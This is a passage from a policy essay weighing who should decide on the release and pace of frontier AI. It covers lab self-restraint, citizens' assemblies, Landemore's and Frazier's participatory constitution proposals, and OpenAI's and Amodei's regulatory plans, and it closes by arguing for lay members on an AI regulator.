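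Anthropic itself decided to move the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training the next generation of models. He says that no incident prompted the decision, and he credits no regulator, outside evaluator or member of the public with a part in it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

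Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay, so they will have better methods when the training run starts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is right, the delay is evidence that a lab will accept a small setback for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a large one. The delay is also voluntary, like the genome project's promise to donors, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

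Amodei (2026) thinks voluntary steps can spread between companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few of them do, Amodei says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Norms could plausibly spread between rivals this way, and the genome scientists had no similar mechanism. However, it works only for practices that recruits care about, and it may fail if a practice would make a company lose its lead. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one defecting company would be enough to endanger the public.

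### Proposals that give the public a say

An American trial suggests that ordinary people can deliberate about AI. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states, who met by video for eight days and questioned eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They considered AI systems built on health records, images of faces, browsing histories and administrative data. They saw benefits and dangers in each field, and agreed that a system which violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Nearly all said afterwards that they could explain what AI is, though that is a modest standard and they were rating themselves. The assembly also did not advise any particular decision-maker, a weakness it shared with many earlier exercises.

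Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to give such assemblies influence by building them into international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But an international body has even less direct control over a lab's release decisions than the Danish Parliament had over the subjects its panels discussed.

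Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, starts with the companies because they can reach people quickly. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do and never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months.
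2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

If time runs out, the first draft would still exist. It would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

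She concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models would distort their views. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any of those societies. She proposes using several models that argue with each other and record their disagreements, although a few labs would still control them all. In Britain, research council dialogues on different subjects kept producing the same general answers. A billion people asked what AI should never do might well do the same, and a lab with an inconclusive weapons test would learn little from such answers.

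Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes giving lay people a role much closer to decision-making. In Frazier (2026), *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing. It would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by labs, research organisations and members of the public. Each public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Labs that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the candidates and could ask the Council to revisit its choice as models improved.

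No lay body described so far has had this kind of power over companies. A lab could refuse, but refusing would cost it money. Frazier knows that earlier attempts at public control have failed, such as Facebook's votes on its own policies, which collapsed for lack of turnout, and he warns of "participation washing". His design avoids the turnout problem by drawing the members at random and giving them a job. It is weaker against capture, because the Council would choose from texts that mostly came from labs and similar organisations, after a briefing prepared by government and industry experts and with CAISI's analysis in front of it. The plan sets no place for dissenting witnesses, who made the Danish panels independent. A constitution governs how a model behaves, so the Council would have no say over whether a model was too dangerous to release.

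### Proposals for expert oversight

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and money. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and how it had responded. The British research councils took on only an informal duty to respond. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty, so Congress would in effect remove the requirement if it underfunded CAISI.

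Despite its title, the blueprint includes no lay members. It leaves decisions about the pace of AI to "democratic processes", by which it mainly means elected representatives, and it would stop states from regulating the same risks. The restriction on states matters for lay influence because the most effective lay board in the earlier record belonged to a city.

Amodei's outline of November 2026 goes further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its main elements:

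- companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents
- government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models
- the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk
- embedded evaluators with employee-like access check each company's safety practices
- a waiting period limits how quickly models can help to build their successors, and further rules moderate the speed of the whole industry

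Unlike OpenAI, Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and also supports Amodei's view that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Other critics think the plan too weak. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that a 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126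 days*, calculate that Amodei's proposed wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the slightly worse previous model. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other.

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to the embedded evaluators that Amodei's September essay had presented as a commitment by companies. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators would either depend on money from the industry's backers or earn a fraction of what the lab staff they worked beside earned, and eventually apply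 to join them. He compared the arrangement to the accountants who audited Enron before it collapsed. The November outline answers the first objection by making evaluators a legal requirement, but it does little about their pay.

Political support for the proposals is uncertain. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

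### Whether regulators need lay members

The case for leaving the job to expert regulators is strong. They can work full time, see classified material and understand why a trial with 30 people in each group proves so little. With binding power, they could make every American lab wait at once, which would solve much of the competition problem that no panel inside one lab can solve. Elected politicians would set their remit, which answers Wolpert's objection to citizens without a mandate. The specialists who reviewed the SPICE balloon delayed a test that many members of the public would probably have allowed, so experts are not always more permissive than lay people. Even Zhang's participants mostly wanted government agencies and the courts to decide who was responsible when an AI system caused harm.

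The case for adding lay members begins with a disagreement between Amodei and Lifland over how the government should decide whether to block a model. Both want it to have that power. Amodei wants the decision to follow a well-defined process, so that officials do not make arbitrary judgements in secret. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. If he is right, a regulator will often be in the position of the lab in the example, facing a one-in-three chance of danger with no formula for how much caution that deserves. Training in machine learning does not help to decide how much caution is right.

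Lay members might also make a regulator harder to capture. Few people understand frontier models, and most of those who do have worked for a lab, hope to, or have friends there. A schoolteacher on the board is unlikely to be offered a job at Anthropic. But she would depend on those same specialists for information, and she might come to share their outlook, as some patients on grant panels seem to have done. Lay members would therefore be most useful in setting the level of caution before the technical testing begins, and in reviewing cases afterwards in which the regulator approved a doubtful model.

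Lay seats would not guarantee any of this, and it is hard to say what the lay majority at Britain's fertility regulator has changed. An AI regulator could avoid that uncertainty by publishing how its lay and expert members voted on each disputed release. After a few years, anyone could then check whether the lay members had changed any of the decisions.
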